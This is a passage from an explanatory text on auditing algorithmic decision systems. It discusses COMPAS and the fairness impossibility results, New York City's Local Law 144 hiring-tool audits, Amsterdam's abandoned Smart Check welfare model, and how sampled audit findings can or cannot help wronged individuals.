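A person in group A who will not reoffend is much more likely to get a bad score, even though nobody has treated group A differently and the score means the same for everyone. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so scores that met Northpointe's standard were bound to produce some gap of this kind.

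Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They wanted a score of 70% to mean a 70% risk in both groups. They also wanted the two groups to have the same average score among non-reoffenders, and the same average score among reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is nearly true. The proof applies however someone arrives at the scores, so replacing COMPAS with a human judge or a readable formula would not remove the conflict.

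An auditor can therefore report both sets of figures, but someone else has to decide which matters more. That depends partly on how courts use the score. If a higher-risk score added ten months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two months longer than white defendants, going by the first row of ProPublica's table. Chouldechova shows that the gap in sentences equals the gap in error rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If a higher-risk score led to extra help instead, the same gap in error rates might worry people much less.

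ProPublica's audit also could not determine what caused the disparity, because Northpointe kept its calculation secret. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the figures of 51% and 39% are partly a result of policing, and no analysis of the scores alone would reveal this.

### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

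The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

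*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. Two companies can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions has a similar weakness, but an Amsterdam court could at least examine what Uber's staff in Kraków had done, whereas the students could see only the employers' websites.

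Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is the sort of thing a rejected applicant could never learn from a letter about their own application. But the figures were often hard to interpret:

- The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may contain few of its own applicants, or none.
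- Some audits used invented test data. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.
- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can change the impact ratios and even which group has the lower one. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or about 27%, and their impact ratio about 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate would be 90 / 150, or 60%, and the men would have the lower ratio, about 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such extremes for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, though they consider the extreme cases unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% of the ratios were below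 0.8.

Even with complete data, an impact ratio shows only whom the tool selects, not whether the people it rejected could have done the job, so a tool that selected people at random would score very well. The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors must decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

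### A model that Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam tested and then abandoned Smart Check, a system meant to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed its history in 2025. The city had chosen a type of model that people can read and had left out characteristics such as gender and nationality. Tests on past cases still showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers gave some of the training cases more weight, and the gap shrank.

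In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation, so the city dropped it.

Smart Check came close to what Rudin recommends, and it still needed an audit. Someone could have read every factor behind a flag and found nothing objectionable, because the bias appeared only when the city compared error rates between groups. One test is also not enough, since a correction that worked on old cases failed on new ones in the pilot. The pilot did not establish whether the caseworkers, who carried on without the model, were any fairer. The city could not use error rates to decide whether it should be scoring welfare applicants at all.

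### One hundred wrong refusals in a thousand

Suppose an audit of the invented bank finds that 100 of its last 1,000 refusals were wrong. A regulator can use this figure to compare the bank with others, order changes and check a year later whether the number has fallen. But a refused applicant learns only that their own refusal has a 10% chance of being wrong.

An auditor who examined all 1,000 files would know which 100 were wrong, but audits usually rely on samples. If the auditor checks 200 files against the original documents and finds 20 errors, the best estimate for all 1,000 is 100, with a margin of error of about 40. The auditor can name the 20 people whose files were found to be wrong, but not the roughly 80 others whose files are among the 800 left unchecked.

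The figure would not help those 80 much in court either. A civil court typically requires a claim to be more likely true than not. If all 1,000 applicants sued with only the audit as evidence, each would have a 10% chance of being right, and the court would reject every claim, including 100 good ones. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant 500 euros, the court could instead order the bank to pay everyone 50 euros. The bank would then pay the right total, but 900 people would receive money they were not owed and 100 would receive a tenth of what they lost.

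Kroll objects that an individual right to an explanation does not address effects on whole groups. Audits can reveal those effects but do not show which individuals were wronged, though a good audit can narrow the search by looking for causes. Suppose a bank made errors on 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of those errors occurred among 200 applicants whose payment records it had matched by name alone. Each of those 200 has a 40% chance of having been affected by an error, compared with 2.5% for each of the other 800. The bank can find most of the errors by reopening 200 files.

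It still has to open them, and the applicant may already know the answer. Someone who missed one payment and reads that the bank counted two doesn't need the 40% figure to spot the mistake. So the easiest way to find the 80 people may be to send all 200 the data the bank used. That would miss anyone who didn't read the letter or reply, and wouldn't help with errors that applicants can't recognise.

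### Who acts on the results

An audit also has to reach someone able and willing to act on it. ProPublica was independent of both the county and Northpointe, but it relied on Florida's strong open-records laws, which would not have given it access to a private bank's files. It also had no power to change anything. In the same year, Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using COMPAS scores, with a warning attached.

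In New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the company or the result, but an auditor known for unfavorable findings may get fewer clients. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Auditors may also lack access to what they need to examine. Most employers rent their software, and according to *Null Compliance*, neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

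Employers have good reason to publish nothing. A low impact ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more. The city relies on complaints to find violations, but an applicant who never received a notice has no reason to complain.

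The law's supporters expected applicants to read the audits and avoid unfair employers. Few people looking for work can be so selective, and the audits are hard to find because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them all and keep the old ones.

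They knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks among the reasons, and predicts that the criticism will lead to stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires further study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

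Amsterdam had fewer of these difficulties because the body that tested the model could also stop it. But a city that runs its own test can decide what result is good enough, as a bank does when it writes its own impact assessment or assurance case. An outside regulator would be a safer judge if it had access to the files and a duty to respond.

A legislature could write that duty into the law. If an audit found more than a set share of wrong refusals, the bank would have to reopen the affected files, tell the applicants and show them the data it had used. The 20 people whose files the auditor had checked would have their decisions corrected at once. The others would have a reason to look at their records, and an official would have to answer them.
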